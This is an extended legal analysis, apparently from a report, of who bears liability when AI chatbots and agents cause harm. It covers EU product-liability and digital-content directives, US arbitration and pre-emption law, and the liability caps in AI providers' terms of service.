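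The judge's duty to raise unfairness helps only people whose cases reach a judge. Consumer bodies can also sue to stop companies from using unfair terms, and software may help them find those terms. *AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts* (Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that scans online contracts for potentially unfair clauses, including liability limits and arbitration clauses. But three decades after Directive 93/13, all six AI services in the 2025 study by Pandit and colleagues still disclaimed any assurance of quality to EU consumers.

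### Product liability that contracts cannot exclude

After a liability cap is struck out, European users, like American ones, must still prove that the company is liable. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), creates liability without requiring proof of fault. Under Article 15, no contract may limit or exclude that liability towards the injured person, though companies can still divide the cost among themselves.

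The Directive covers AI systems and programs that people use through the cloud, according to the recitals that explain its purpose, so OpenAI would gain little by describing ChatGPT as a "software based service", as it has in US litigation. The Directive also covers free products if a company supplies them in the course of business. A company cannot escape liability by warning users that answers may contain mistakes, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to the recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm it causes.

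The injured person does not need a contract with the company. If someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, a victim could sue the developer, and the attacker's crime would not by itself reduce what the developer owes. The victim would have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which may be very difficult. The Directive eases this burden somewhat by letting a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

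Wrong answers raise a harder question, because the recitals also state that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company will surely compare its chatbot's advice about a medicine to that column. The user can reply that the newspaper only printed an author's words, while the chatbot's software generated the answer, so the fault lies in how the product works. The user's argument seems stronger, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

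Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that are not used for work. Purely financial loss does not count. The user in hospital could recover her medical costs, but the one who lost $20,000 after a wrong answer could not use the Directive. Most mistakes by a shopping or banking agent would also fall outside it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

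The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. A week later, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

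The new product rules apply to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old directive nor the new one, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Products already on the market stay under the old rules. It is unclear which rules apply to a chatbot that went on sale in 2022 and whose underlying model has changed many times since. A user would argue that each new model is a new product, and the company would argue that it has only updated the old one.

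Directives also need national legislation, and many states are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, and the firm knew of no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to a coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) noted that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Northern Ireland must also meet the deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. In a state that misses it, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. But judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the victim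 may have a claim against the state.

National laws will differ a little, for example on whether a company can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal to AI developers, who often cannot explain why a model fails. According to Reed Smith, Germany is keeping it for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

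### Digital services that do not work as they should

Another EU law, Directive 2019/770, deals with digital services that are substandard but injure no one. It covers consumers who pay with money and, in most cases, those who provide personal data instead. The service must match its description, be fit for the purposes for which people normally use such services, and have the quality a consumer can reasonably expect. The company must supply the updates, including security updates, needed to keep the service up to these standards.

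An "as is" clause cannot remove these duties. A company may depart from the normal standard only if it tells the consumer which particular characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts the shortfall, so one tick box for the whole contract is not enough. This exception resembles Lemley's proposal on real agreement, and Newman and Sawicki's doubts about consent apply to it too.

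The harder question is what quality a consumer can reasonably expect from a chatbot. Almost everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, so one wrong answer would probably not breach the standard, but an assistant that regularly invented tax rules might. A consumer whose claim succeeds can have the service fixed, pay less for it or end the contract. The Directive leaves damages to national law, so a user who paid $240 for a year's service and lost $20,000 because of it might get back some of the $240 under the Directive and have to claim the $20,000 separately.

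In the US, by contrast, most warranties are default rules that an "as is" notice can remove. But Massachusetts, for example, does not let sellers disclaim implied warranties on consumer goods, and under the Uniform Commercial Code, limiting damages for injuries from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable. Under the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product cannot disclaim the implied ones. A company can avoid this rule by giving no written warranty, though, and the Act covers only tangible products. None of these rules clearly applies to a chatbot on a website. Zamir and Ayres find mandatory rules throughout US law, in areas such as interest rates and wages, but fewer than in most legal systems.

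### Duties for AI systems, and where regulation begins

Legislators could use mandatory terms to require safer AI products as well as to preserve claims for compensation. Take the travel agency whose booking assistant runs on OpenAI's models. A statute could give every traveller who uses it four rights:

| Duty | What the legislature has to decide | Closest European model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of what the agent does | Which actions, for how long, who may see them | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
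| Provide a way to stop the agent | How fast it must work, what happens to half-finished bookings | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
| Ask the user before acting | Which actions, above what price | Rules on approving electronic payments |
| Give notice of model changes | What counts as a change, how early to warn | Directive 2019/770, for consumers |

The last duty would need the least new law. Under Directive 2019/770, a company that changes a continuing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working properly must have a valid reason stated in the contract and must inform the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the company must give reasonable advance notice and usually let the consumer leave free of charge within 30 days. A legislature would mainly have to decide whether replacing the model behind an assistant counts as such a change when the interface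 stays the same. The travel agency would also want notice from OpenAI, but the Directive protects only consumers.

It is unclear who would enforce the other three duties. A traveller who discovers that the assistant keeps no logs has not lost anything yet and would gain little or nothing by suing. The logs become useful only after a disputed booking, when it is too late to create them. If the legislature wants companies to comply beforehand, it needs an agency that can inspect them, which is ordinary regulation.

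The legislature could instead leave the design to the company and change who pays when something goes wrong. For example, a statute could provide that a user owes nothing for a purchase above $200 that they did not confirm. The agency could still let its assistant book without asking, but at its own risk. US law already takes a similar approach to some errors in automated transactions. For logs, the legislature could build on the presumption in the Product Liability Directive. That presumption applies when a company fails to disclose evidence at its disposal, so it may not cover a company that never kept logs. A statute would have to extend it to such companies.

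Rules of this kind need less technical detail because the legislature only has to describe the dispute. They also let a company choose the cheaper option, which may be to pay for occasional mistaken bookings rather than prevent them. That is acceptable when the loss is an unwanted hotel room, but much less so when the agent controls medical equipment.

Mandatory terms are least suited to requiring a stop control. A statute could protect the traveller by making the agency pay for anything the assistant does after the traveller has told it to stop. But an assistant that keeps acting can also harm people outside the contract, such as a hotel that receives thousands of false bookings. Zamir and Ayres distinguish rules that protect the parties from rules that protect outsiders, and a contract term is poorly suited to protecting the hotel. The traveller has no reason to insist on a control that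 mainly benefits the hotel, and the hotel cannot enforce the traveller's contract.

The EU's AI Act directly requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging and human oversight, including, where appropriate, a "stop" button or similar procedure, and authorities can fine companies that do not comply. Such duties take a long time to work out. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, partly because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. A legislature that wrote the same duties into consumer contracts would need the same standards, and would have to leave enforcement to customers who cannot inspect the system.

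## Arbitration clauses and federal limits on state invalidity rules

A law that voids or requires a contract term helps a customer only when someone applies it to that customer's contract. Under just over half of the contracts that Newman and Sawicki surveyed, that person is usually a private arbitrator. Federal law protects arbitration clauses from most state attempts to make them unenforceable.

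### How a void cap stays out of court

In the earlier example, an invented company's chatbot costs 1,000 customers $2,000 each. Suppose that state law plainly voids the company's $240 cap, and one customer sues in court and asks to represent the other 999. The company can ask the judge to send the case to arbitration instead of defending the cap.

If the contract has a delegation clause, the judge will send the case to arbitration without deciding whether the arbitration agreement is valid, unless the customer objects to the delegation clause specifically. In *Williams v. Moon Active*, such a clause left a minor's cancellation to the arbitrator. The class-action waiver keeps the other 999 customers out of the case, and few lawyers will take a single customer's claim.

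The arbitrator may well find the cap void, but the company can still rely on it against the next customer. If the arbitrator wrongly enforces the cap, a court will almost certainly let the mistake stand, because US judges can overturn awards only on narrow grounds such as corruption.

This matters beyond the individual customer because much of US law depends on private lawsuits. Newman and Sawicki give the example of antitrust, where private parties file hundreds of cases in a typical year and federal agencies bring at most a few dozen.

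### The saving clause and what the Supreme Court made of it

Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925, when judges often refused to hold businesses to their promises to arbitrate. Section 2 makes written arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that exist "at law or in equity for the revocation of any contract". This exception, known as the saving clause, lets a state apply its rules on fraud, duress and unconscionability to an arbitration agreement, as long as it applies them to other contracts too. The Act binds state courts as well as federal ones.

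The Federal Arbitration Act can override even a state contract rule that isn't specific to arbitration. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that the company had advertised as free. California judges at the time generally refused to enforce class waivers in standard-form consumer contracts when a company had allegedly cheated many people out of small sums, whether or not the contract mentioned arbitration. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Act overrode this rule. The majority thought that class proceedings would defeat the Act's purpose by making arbitration slower, more formal and riskier for companies.

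AT&T's clause was unusually generous. The company paid the costs of any claim that was not frivolous and promised at least $7,500 to a customer who won more than its last offer, so the majority could say that the Concepcions were better off arbitrating. But the decision also protects companies that offer no such terms. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a class waiver against merchants who would have had to spend several hundred thousand dollars on expert evidence to win at most $38,549 each. Someone trying to prove that an AI system was defective could easily find that the expert evidence costs more than the claim is worth.

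Courts enforce delegation clauses under *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010). Antonio Jackson sued his employer for race discrimination and argued that his whole arbitration agreement was unconscionable, a question the agreement left to the arbitrator. The Court, again divided five to four, held that a judge could consider only an objection to the delegation clause itself, which Jackson had not made. A chatbot user's lawyer therefore has to explain why it is unfair to let an arbitrator decide whether the agreement is fair, which is harder than arguing against a $240 cap. Some companies let judges decide more. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, reserved disputes over enforceability and the class-action waiver for the courts of San Francisco.

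In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not single out arbitration, even through a rule that doesn't mention it but disfavors contracts with its main features. Relatives of two nursing-home residents had signed arbitration agreements for them under powers of attorney. Kentucky's highest court refused to enforce the agreements because the powers of attorney did not expressly allow the relatives to give up the right to a jury, and the Supreme Court reversed. A state rule that let AI agents accept any term for their users except an arbitration clause would probably be struck down for the same reason.

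Penalizing companies that require arbitration does not avoid this federal limit either. California passed a law in 2019 that left signed arbitration agreements valid but punished employers who required workers to sign them. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode that law too.

### What a state may still do

The Arbitration Act protects the agreement to arbitrate, but not a liability cap in the same contract. A state can void the cap, and the arbitrator ought to apply the state's rule. States can also require proper notice of the terms, a requirement the Ninth Circuit enforced in *Chabolla*, and they can invalidate an arbitration agreement that is unfair by the standards they apply to any contract.

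State attorneys general can sue in court even if users agreed to arbitrate. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could sue a restaurant chain over its treatment of an employee who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency itself had not agreed to arbitrate. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's terms of use should not require the eight states suing it to arbitrate.

States have some room to regulate how companies behave once arbitration begins. California lets a consumer or employee return to court if the company fails to pay its arbitration fees on time. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that the Arbitration Act allows this, though it excused late payments that are not deliberate. A.F. said that Character.AI had refused to take part in the arbitration it had demanded. In California, a company that refused by withholding its fees could lose the right to arbitrate.

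Claimants have also used fees to put pressure on companies. Companies usually pay most of the cost of each consumer or employment arbitration, so lawyers began to file thousands of individual claims together, a tactic known as mass arbitration. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers. DoorDash's filing fee was $1,900 per courier, or more than $9 million in total before any hearings.

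Companies responded by rewriting their clauses, one of which led to *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024). Ticketmaster, which Live Nation owns, had moved its customers' disputes to a new arbitration company, New Era ADR. When many similar claims arrived, an arbitrator would decide three test cases and apply the results to the other claimants, who had no part in those cases. The rules limited evidence and gave the two sides unequal rights of appeal. Ticketmaster had also applied the new terms to existing claims.

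Ticket buyers who accused the companies of monopoly pricing specifically challenged the delegation clause. The Ninth Circuit held that the clause and the whole arbitration agreement were unconscionable under California law. It also held, as a separate ground, that the Arbitration Act does not protect a procedure so unlike ordinary arbitration, so California's old rule on class waivers could apply. The Supreme Court declined to hear Live Nation's appeal in October 2025.

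*Heckman* gives AI users a way to avoid a badly designed arbitration clause, but a company can easily write a better one. OpenAI's December 2024 terms grouped similar claims into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees per batch, so 5,000 claims would require 100 sets of fees. Claimants would take part in their own batch, which answers the most serious objection to Ticketmaster's version.

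### Exceptions that only Congress can make

A state cannot simply exempt AI disputes from arbitration, but Congress can. The Military Lending Act of 2006 makes arbitration agreements unenforceable against service members and their dependants in disputes over most consumer credit, and it expressly overrides the Arbitration Act. A 2022 federal law lets people who allege sexual assault or harassment refuse arbitration and class waivers they agreed to before the dispute arose. A judge decides whether that law applies, even if the contract delegates the question to the arbitrator. The law may already cover some AI cases, such as a claim by a worker whose colleagues used an AI tool to make sexual images of her.

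A general AI exception would need the same clear language, which S. 2367 has and the AI LEAD Act lacks. A House discussion draft of June 2026, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), contains a narrower exception for employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. They could not lose the draft's protection "by any agreement requiring a covered individual to engage in arbitration". The exception would not cover users of the systems they report on.

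### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The second federal limit is newer and less settled. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express pre-emption, where a federal statute or regulation contains wording that overrides state law, from implied pre-emption, where a court infers it. The arbitration cases involve implied pre-emption.

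In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That November, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, and a month later he signed an executive order to promote such a standard (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

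An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. This order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and directed the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state AI laws. Colorado was the first state affected. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes how the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the state's AI discrimination law. The court suspended enforcement without ruling on the merits because Colorado was about to replace the law, which it did in May 2026.

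In a proposed policy statement in July, the FTC argued that the liability provisions in Colorado's replacement law still put "pressure" on developers to alter their models' outputs. Altering them could amount to deception under section 5 of the FTC Act, so federal law might override the state's. A policy statement does not bind judges, and the FTC Act has no clause overriding state law, so Colorado has a good answer if the argument reaches a court. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

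Federal officials can also stop a state bill that they have no legal power to block. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on the most advanced AI models died in the state senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter about it.

### Would ordinary contract law survive?

Most AI pre-emption proposals contain an exception for "generally applicable" laws, and a common argument is that contract law would be safe because it does not single out AI. But in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) found very little agreement on what the phrase means. The exception probably does not cover a law aimed at AI companies. Bullock's hard cases include Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans copying a musician's voice by any technology but was passed because of AI. If a state passed a statute after a chatbot scandal that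 voided liability caps in "all consumer software", it would raise the same doubt, whereas section 1668 of the California Civil Code would not, because it has nothing to do with software.

How much the phrase matters depends on how much state law a proposal overrides to begin with.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | General contract law | An AI-specific statute voiding liability caps |
|---|---|---|---|
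| Moratorium, 2025 (removed) | Laws "regulating" AI, for ten years | In doubt | Overridden |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI developers' liability | Depends on the bill's wording | Probably overridden for developers |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Survives | Probably survives |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers about disclosing, auditing and reporting catastrophic risks | Survives | Survives, with one exception |

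The moratorium would have been the most dangerous for users. It exempted a requirement under a generally applicable law only if the state had "imposed [it] in the same manner" on other systems with "comparable functions". *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned opposition paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, pointed out that AI often replaces a person, so no comparable system may exist. It also argued that the Supreme Court treats ordinary injury claims as a form of regulation. In addition, the exceptions were joined by "and", and the first covered only laws whose main purpose was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help its deployment. Read literally, they would have exempted no contract doctrine. A judge might have rejected that reading because it would give the words about general laws no effect, but a company would have argued for it.

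The White House framework then asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). If Congress did so, users would lose the claims themselves, even if judges could still strike out every waiver.

Bills since then have been narrower. The Great American AI Act, a draft released by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the bill would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability, as well as general laws and rules on what happens after deployment. A rule about a chatbot's terms of use concerns what happens after deployment, even if it names AI. The National Law Review says another bill, the TRUMP AMERICA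 AI Act, expressly spares generally applicable law, "including common law".

In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which has the most precise wording. Section 9 stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas of catastrophic-risk regulation: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws that Section 9 is aimed at. States keep the power to enforce "generally applicable laws" that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". They may also regulate the use and deployment of AI systems "via consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal, or privacy laws", as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation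 or release. Separate exceptions cover the protection of minors and state governments' own use of AI.

A state statute that voided every AI company's $100 liability cap would therefore survive the FRONTIER Act without needing an exception, because a liability cap has nothing to do with audits or incident reports. Federal law could leave other invalidity rules without effect. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have voided waivers of liability under its own safety duties, and a ban like that would have nothing to protect if federal law removed the duties. Some mandatory terms would also be at risk. Section 9 covers disclosures to any "other person", so a state probably could not require a developer to promise its business customers the results of its tests for catastrophic risks.

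Neither wording is final. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text still to come. Senate negotiators have worked on a bill that would create a federal duty of care and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

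So a state's rule is most likely to last if it covers all consumer contracts, which also suits the saving clause of the Arbitration Act. Even then, *Concepcion* shows that a court can find a generally applicable rule impliedly pre-empted.

### Choosing another state's law

A company that dislikes one state's rules can try to choose another state's by contract. A choice-of-law clause selects the law that governs the contract, and a choice-of-forum clause selects where the parties must bring disputes.

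Judges in most states honour a choice of law if the chosen state has some reasonable connection with the deal. The main exception applies when the chosen law would offend a fundamental policy of another state, that state has a materially greater interest in the dispute, and its law would have applied without the clause. A user in Alaska, whose courts are strict about negligence waivers, could use this exception against a chatbot company that chose a more lenient state's law. But a forum clause may move the case to a court in California, and an arbitration clause may leave the choice between the two laws to an arbitrator, whose mistakes courts generally will not correct.

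Clauses that dictate where customers must sue are hard to avoid. Eulala Shute, a passenger from Washington State, was injured on a cruise ship off Mexico, and her ticket required her to sue in Florida. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court enforced the clause although nobody had negotiated it, partly because passengers might benefit from lower fares. State courts sometimes refuse to enforce such clauses. In 2001 a California appeal court rejected AOL's clause requiring customers to sue in Virginia, where they would have lost the right to a class action and the protection of California's consumer statute.

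For now, choice-of-law clauses often extend California's rules to users elsewhere. A user in Alabama whose contract is governed by California law can rely on section 1668. If California passed a much stricter statute, companies could respond by changing their terms. The social network X changed its terms in November 2024 to move its users' disputes to courts in Texas.

A state legislature can let people cancel contract terms that would send their disputes elsewhere or deprive them of the state's law. California does this for most employees who work mainly in the state, and a federal appeals court accepted in 2022 that such a cancellation makes a forum clause unenforceable even in federal court. A similar statute could protect AI users, although companies would probably argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides it when the clause sends disputes to arbitration.

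European consumers have more protection on both points. When a company directs its business to a consumer's country, EU law lets the consumer sue there and keep any local legal protections that a contract cannot remove, whatever law the terms select. In the UK, an arbitration clause does not bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less.

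## Service terms for AI agents

If a chatbot recommends the wrong flight, the user can still decide not to book it. An AI agent can book the flight itself, so by the time the user notices the mistake, they may already have paid the airline and be bound by a contract. Agents also send messages, change files and use other companies' websites, so their mistakes can affect people who never accepted the AI company's terms.

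AI companies usually argue that users should check what the system produces, but checking works better for answers than for actions. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users agree not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". A user can check an answer before relying on it, but may learn of a purchase only after the agent has made it. Users could avoid this by approving every step, but that would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

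### Who answers for the agent's actions

OpenAI added a clause on agents to its service terms on 30 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. The clause covers "dots", OpenAI's name for its autonomous agents, and related features. The 13 November version makes users responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also supervise the agent as closely as the task's possible consequences demand, and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider.

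The other main providers take a similar position. Anthropic makes its users responsible for "all Actions". Microsoft's (2025) Copilot terms, published in October 2025, make users "solely responsible for those Actions and any results or consequences". They also describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", wording that Microsoft later planned to change, according to ITPro. Google's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* also make business customers solely responsible for supervising their agents and for everything the agents do.

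Loyal Agents, a project to give AI agents duties of loyalty to their users, compared the consumer terms of four providers in April 2026. The table combines its findings with OpenAI's current terms, Anthropic's terms and Microsoft's October 2025 terms.

| Consumer product | Responsibility for actions | Liability cap, whichever is greater | Does the company deny being the user's legal agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
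| ChatGPT | The user's, including transactions | 12 months' fees or $100 | Only in its business terms |
| Claude | The user's, for "all Actions" | Six months' fees or $100 | Not in its consumer terms |
| Gemini | The user's, for account activity | 12 months' fees or $200 | Not in its consumer terms |
| Grok, from xAI | The user's, at their sole risk | Fees paid or $100 | Only in its enterprise terms |
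| Copilot | "Solely" the user's | Set in a separate agreement | Not in the Copilot terms |

Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic, even if the agent had access to a bank account holding thousands. Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser can shop for its users, caps its liability at $100 or six months' fees, according to ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap*. Microsoft and Anthropic also require individual users to indemnify them for claims arising from their use of the service, but OpenAI does not.

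Companies that offer shopping inside an assistant avoid becoming parties to the sale. Microsoft refers product disputes to the merchant and payment disputes to the bank. Under Google Pay's terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a purchase is "solely between you and the Seller".

A clause making the user "responsible" for an agent's actions cannot determine what the user owes an airline, because the airline is not a party to the AI company's terms. Between the user and the AI company, the clause supports an argument that the user accepted the risk of the agent's mistakes, but it may not be clear enough to excuse the company from its own negligence. The cap on liability will probably matter more in a lawsuit against the company, because it usually covers negligence clearly. Anthropic's cap, for example, mentions negligence expressly.

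### The company as the user's legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal, with the principal's consent and under their control. An estate agent selling a house is one example. Legal agents must follow instructions and put the principal's interests first, and they owe compensation if they don't. Software cannot be a legal agent because it is not a person, but the company that runs it might be.

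Loyal Agents found that none of the four consumer contracts expressly ruled out the provider being the user's legal agent. OpenAI's business agreement does, stating that OpenAI and the customer are "not legal partners or agents". A ChatGPT user could therefore point out that OpenAI's terms describe its agents as acting "on your behalf", and argue that OpenAI has taken on a legal agent's duties. OpenAI would answer that it supplies a tool which the user controls. The contract's wording would not settle the question, because judges look at how the parties actually dealt with each other. For the same reason, the denial in the business agreement helps OpenAI but is not conclusive.

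This argument could help users more than striking out the responsibility clause would, because it would give them a claim. A legal agent who ignores an instruction is liable for the resulting loss, even if the loss is purely financial. The user would still have to defeat the liability cap to recover more than a few hundred dollars.

### How software can bind its user

The main US statute on automated contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Its definition of an electronic agent includes programs that start or respond to transactions without human review, so it probably covers AI agents.

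Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing or what terms they agreed to. An agent can also form a contract with a person. So a user cannot escape a purchase just by proving that they never saw it. But section 14 does not make every automated deal valid. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, and the seller must show that the agent's act counts as the user's. The official comments to the Act make this fairly easy by treating agents as tools of the people who use them. New York relies on its own statute and on a federal law that also recognises automated contracts but has no general rule on mistakes.

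Section 10 of UETA covers mistakes. Suppose a shopper who wants one mug types 100 on a shop's website, and the site sends the order without showing a page for checking it. The shopper can undo the order if they promptly tell the shop, take reasonable steps to return the mugs, and haven't benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right by contract, so it is a mandatory term.

Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that this right extends to mistakes by a customer's own shopping agent. In their example, an agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They conclude that the customer can reverse the sale if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, regardless of the provider's disclaimers. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section in much the same way.

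The wording does not support this reading. The right covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with *another* person's electronic agent. When an assistant orders 100 mugs for someone who asked for one, the assistant, rather than the individual, has made the error, and the assistant was working for the individual. The shop's own program may have worked correctly.

A user could try two arguments to get around the wording. The first is that the assistant's acts count as the user's, so its errors should count as the user's too. But the statute distinguishes individuals from electronic agents, and most shops display an order for review before taking payment, which gives a chance to correct the error even if the assistant clicks past the page. The second is that the assistant is the AI company's electronic agent, so a user who gave it a careless instruction made an error in dealing with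 someone else's program. At best, that would undo something between the user and the AI company, and it is hard to see why it would cancel the shop's sale.

Section 10 fits better when the seller also runs the agent. If a traveller gives an airline's own booking assistant the wrong date, and the assistant books without asking for confirmation, the traveller can probably undo the booking. Even then, the section covers the traveller's mistake, not one by the assistant.

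Another part of section 10 may become useful as companies adopt common systems for agents' payments. It applies only when a user and a shop have agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as checking each order against the user's spending limit. If only the shop skips the procedure, the user can avoid an order that it would have caught.

When neither rule applies, section 10 leaves the mistake to other law, including the general law of mistake. According to Stern and Greenwood's account of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a person can escape a contract because of their own mistake only if it concerned a basic assumption, had a material effect and was not a risk they bore. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable. A shop might have reason to query a household's order for 100 identical mugs, but it has little reason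 to query most other things an agent might buy by mistake.

### An agent buys the wrong $3,000 ticket

Stern and Greenwood also imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. Suppose the customer pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $3,000.

Under section 14 of UETA, the customer probably has a binding contract with the airline. Section 10 does not help, because the customer made no error and the airline had no reason to think that a customer booked to Paris wanted to go to Texas. The best protection is a mandatory rule from outside contract law. US transport regulations have long required airlines to hold a booking at the quoted price for 24 hours or let the customer cancel it for free within that time, if the flight is at least a week away. A customer who notices the mistake in the confirmation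 email that evening may therefore be able to cancel without losing any money.

After 24 hours, the customer could follow OpenAI's terms and raise the error with the card company. This will often fail. Federal law limits what cardholders owe for unauthorised use, but a customer who gave the agent a card to buy a ticket has probably authorised the payment, and the airline supplied what the agent ordered.

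That leaves a claim against OpenAI, where the clause that matters is the $240 cap. The customer has three ways to attack it:

- **Unconscionability.** The cap would return 8% of the ticket price, far more than the 0.1% in the hospital example. The customer can argue that OpenAI invites people to hand over their payment details and then limits its risk to the price of a subscription. That is a respectable argument, but a judge could easily uphold the cap for a purely financial loss.
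- **Public policy.** An agent that spends a customer's money fits the *Tunkl* test better than a chatbot does, but judges now apply that test so narrowly that the customer would probably need to prove gross negligence. It would help if OpenAI had known for months that the agent confused cities with the same name.
- **Mandatory terms.** No US rule clearly gives the customer a warranty that an online agent will work properly. An EU consumer could demand a price reduction for a substandard digital service, but would need national law to recover the $3,000, since the Product Liability Directive does not cover financial loss.

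A court would probably enforce the cap, leaving the customer to pay at least $2,760. If it didn't, the customer would still need a legal ground for making OpenAI pay. Negligence is a weak ground when the loss is purely financial. The argument that OpenAI acted as a legal agent and disobeyed an instruction is better but untested, so the customer would probably pay for the ticket even without the cap.

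### An agent accepts an arbitration clause its user never saw

In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) expects ordinary disputes such as one over a household shopping agent that buys a replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a subscription. Suppose a user asks for one $40 water filter. The agent ticks a box on the shop's website accepting terms that nobody in the household reads, and the shop charges $40 every month. The terms also require arbitration and bar class actions.

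The relevant clause is in the shop's terms, and the user can first argue that they never agreed to it. *Chabolla* requires clear agreement from the user, and here only the agent ticked the box. The shop can say that anyone who sends an agent to buy something authorises it to accept the usual terms of sale, just as a company's purchasing manager can sign a supplier's form. The user can answer that they authorised the agent to buy only one filter. That answer works well against the subscription but is weaker against the arbitration clause, because such clauses are common in online sales and *Kindred* prevents a state from requiring special authority for arbitration alone.

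A judge normally decides whether an arbitration agreement exists, even when the contract leaves disputes about its validity to the arbitrator. A user who argues that the AI agent had no authority to accept the arbitration clause is therefore more likely to get a hearing in court than one who argues only that the clause is unfair.

How the agent placed the order also matters. Patel points out that an order sent directly from one computer system to another may leave good evidence of the purchase but little evidence that anybody accepted the shop's terms. The arbitration clause could then fail for lack of agreement, while the sale of the filter stands.

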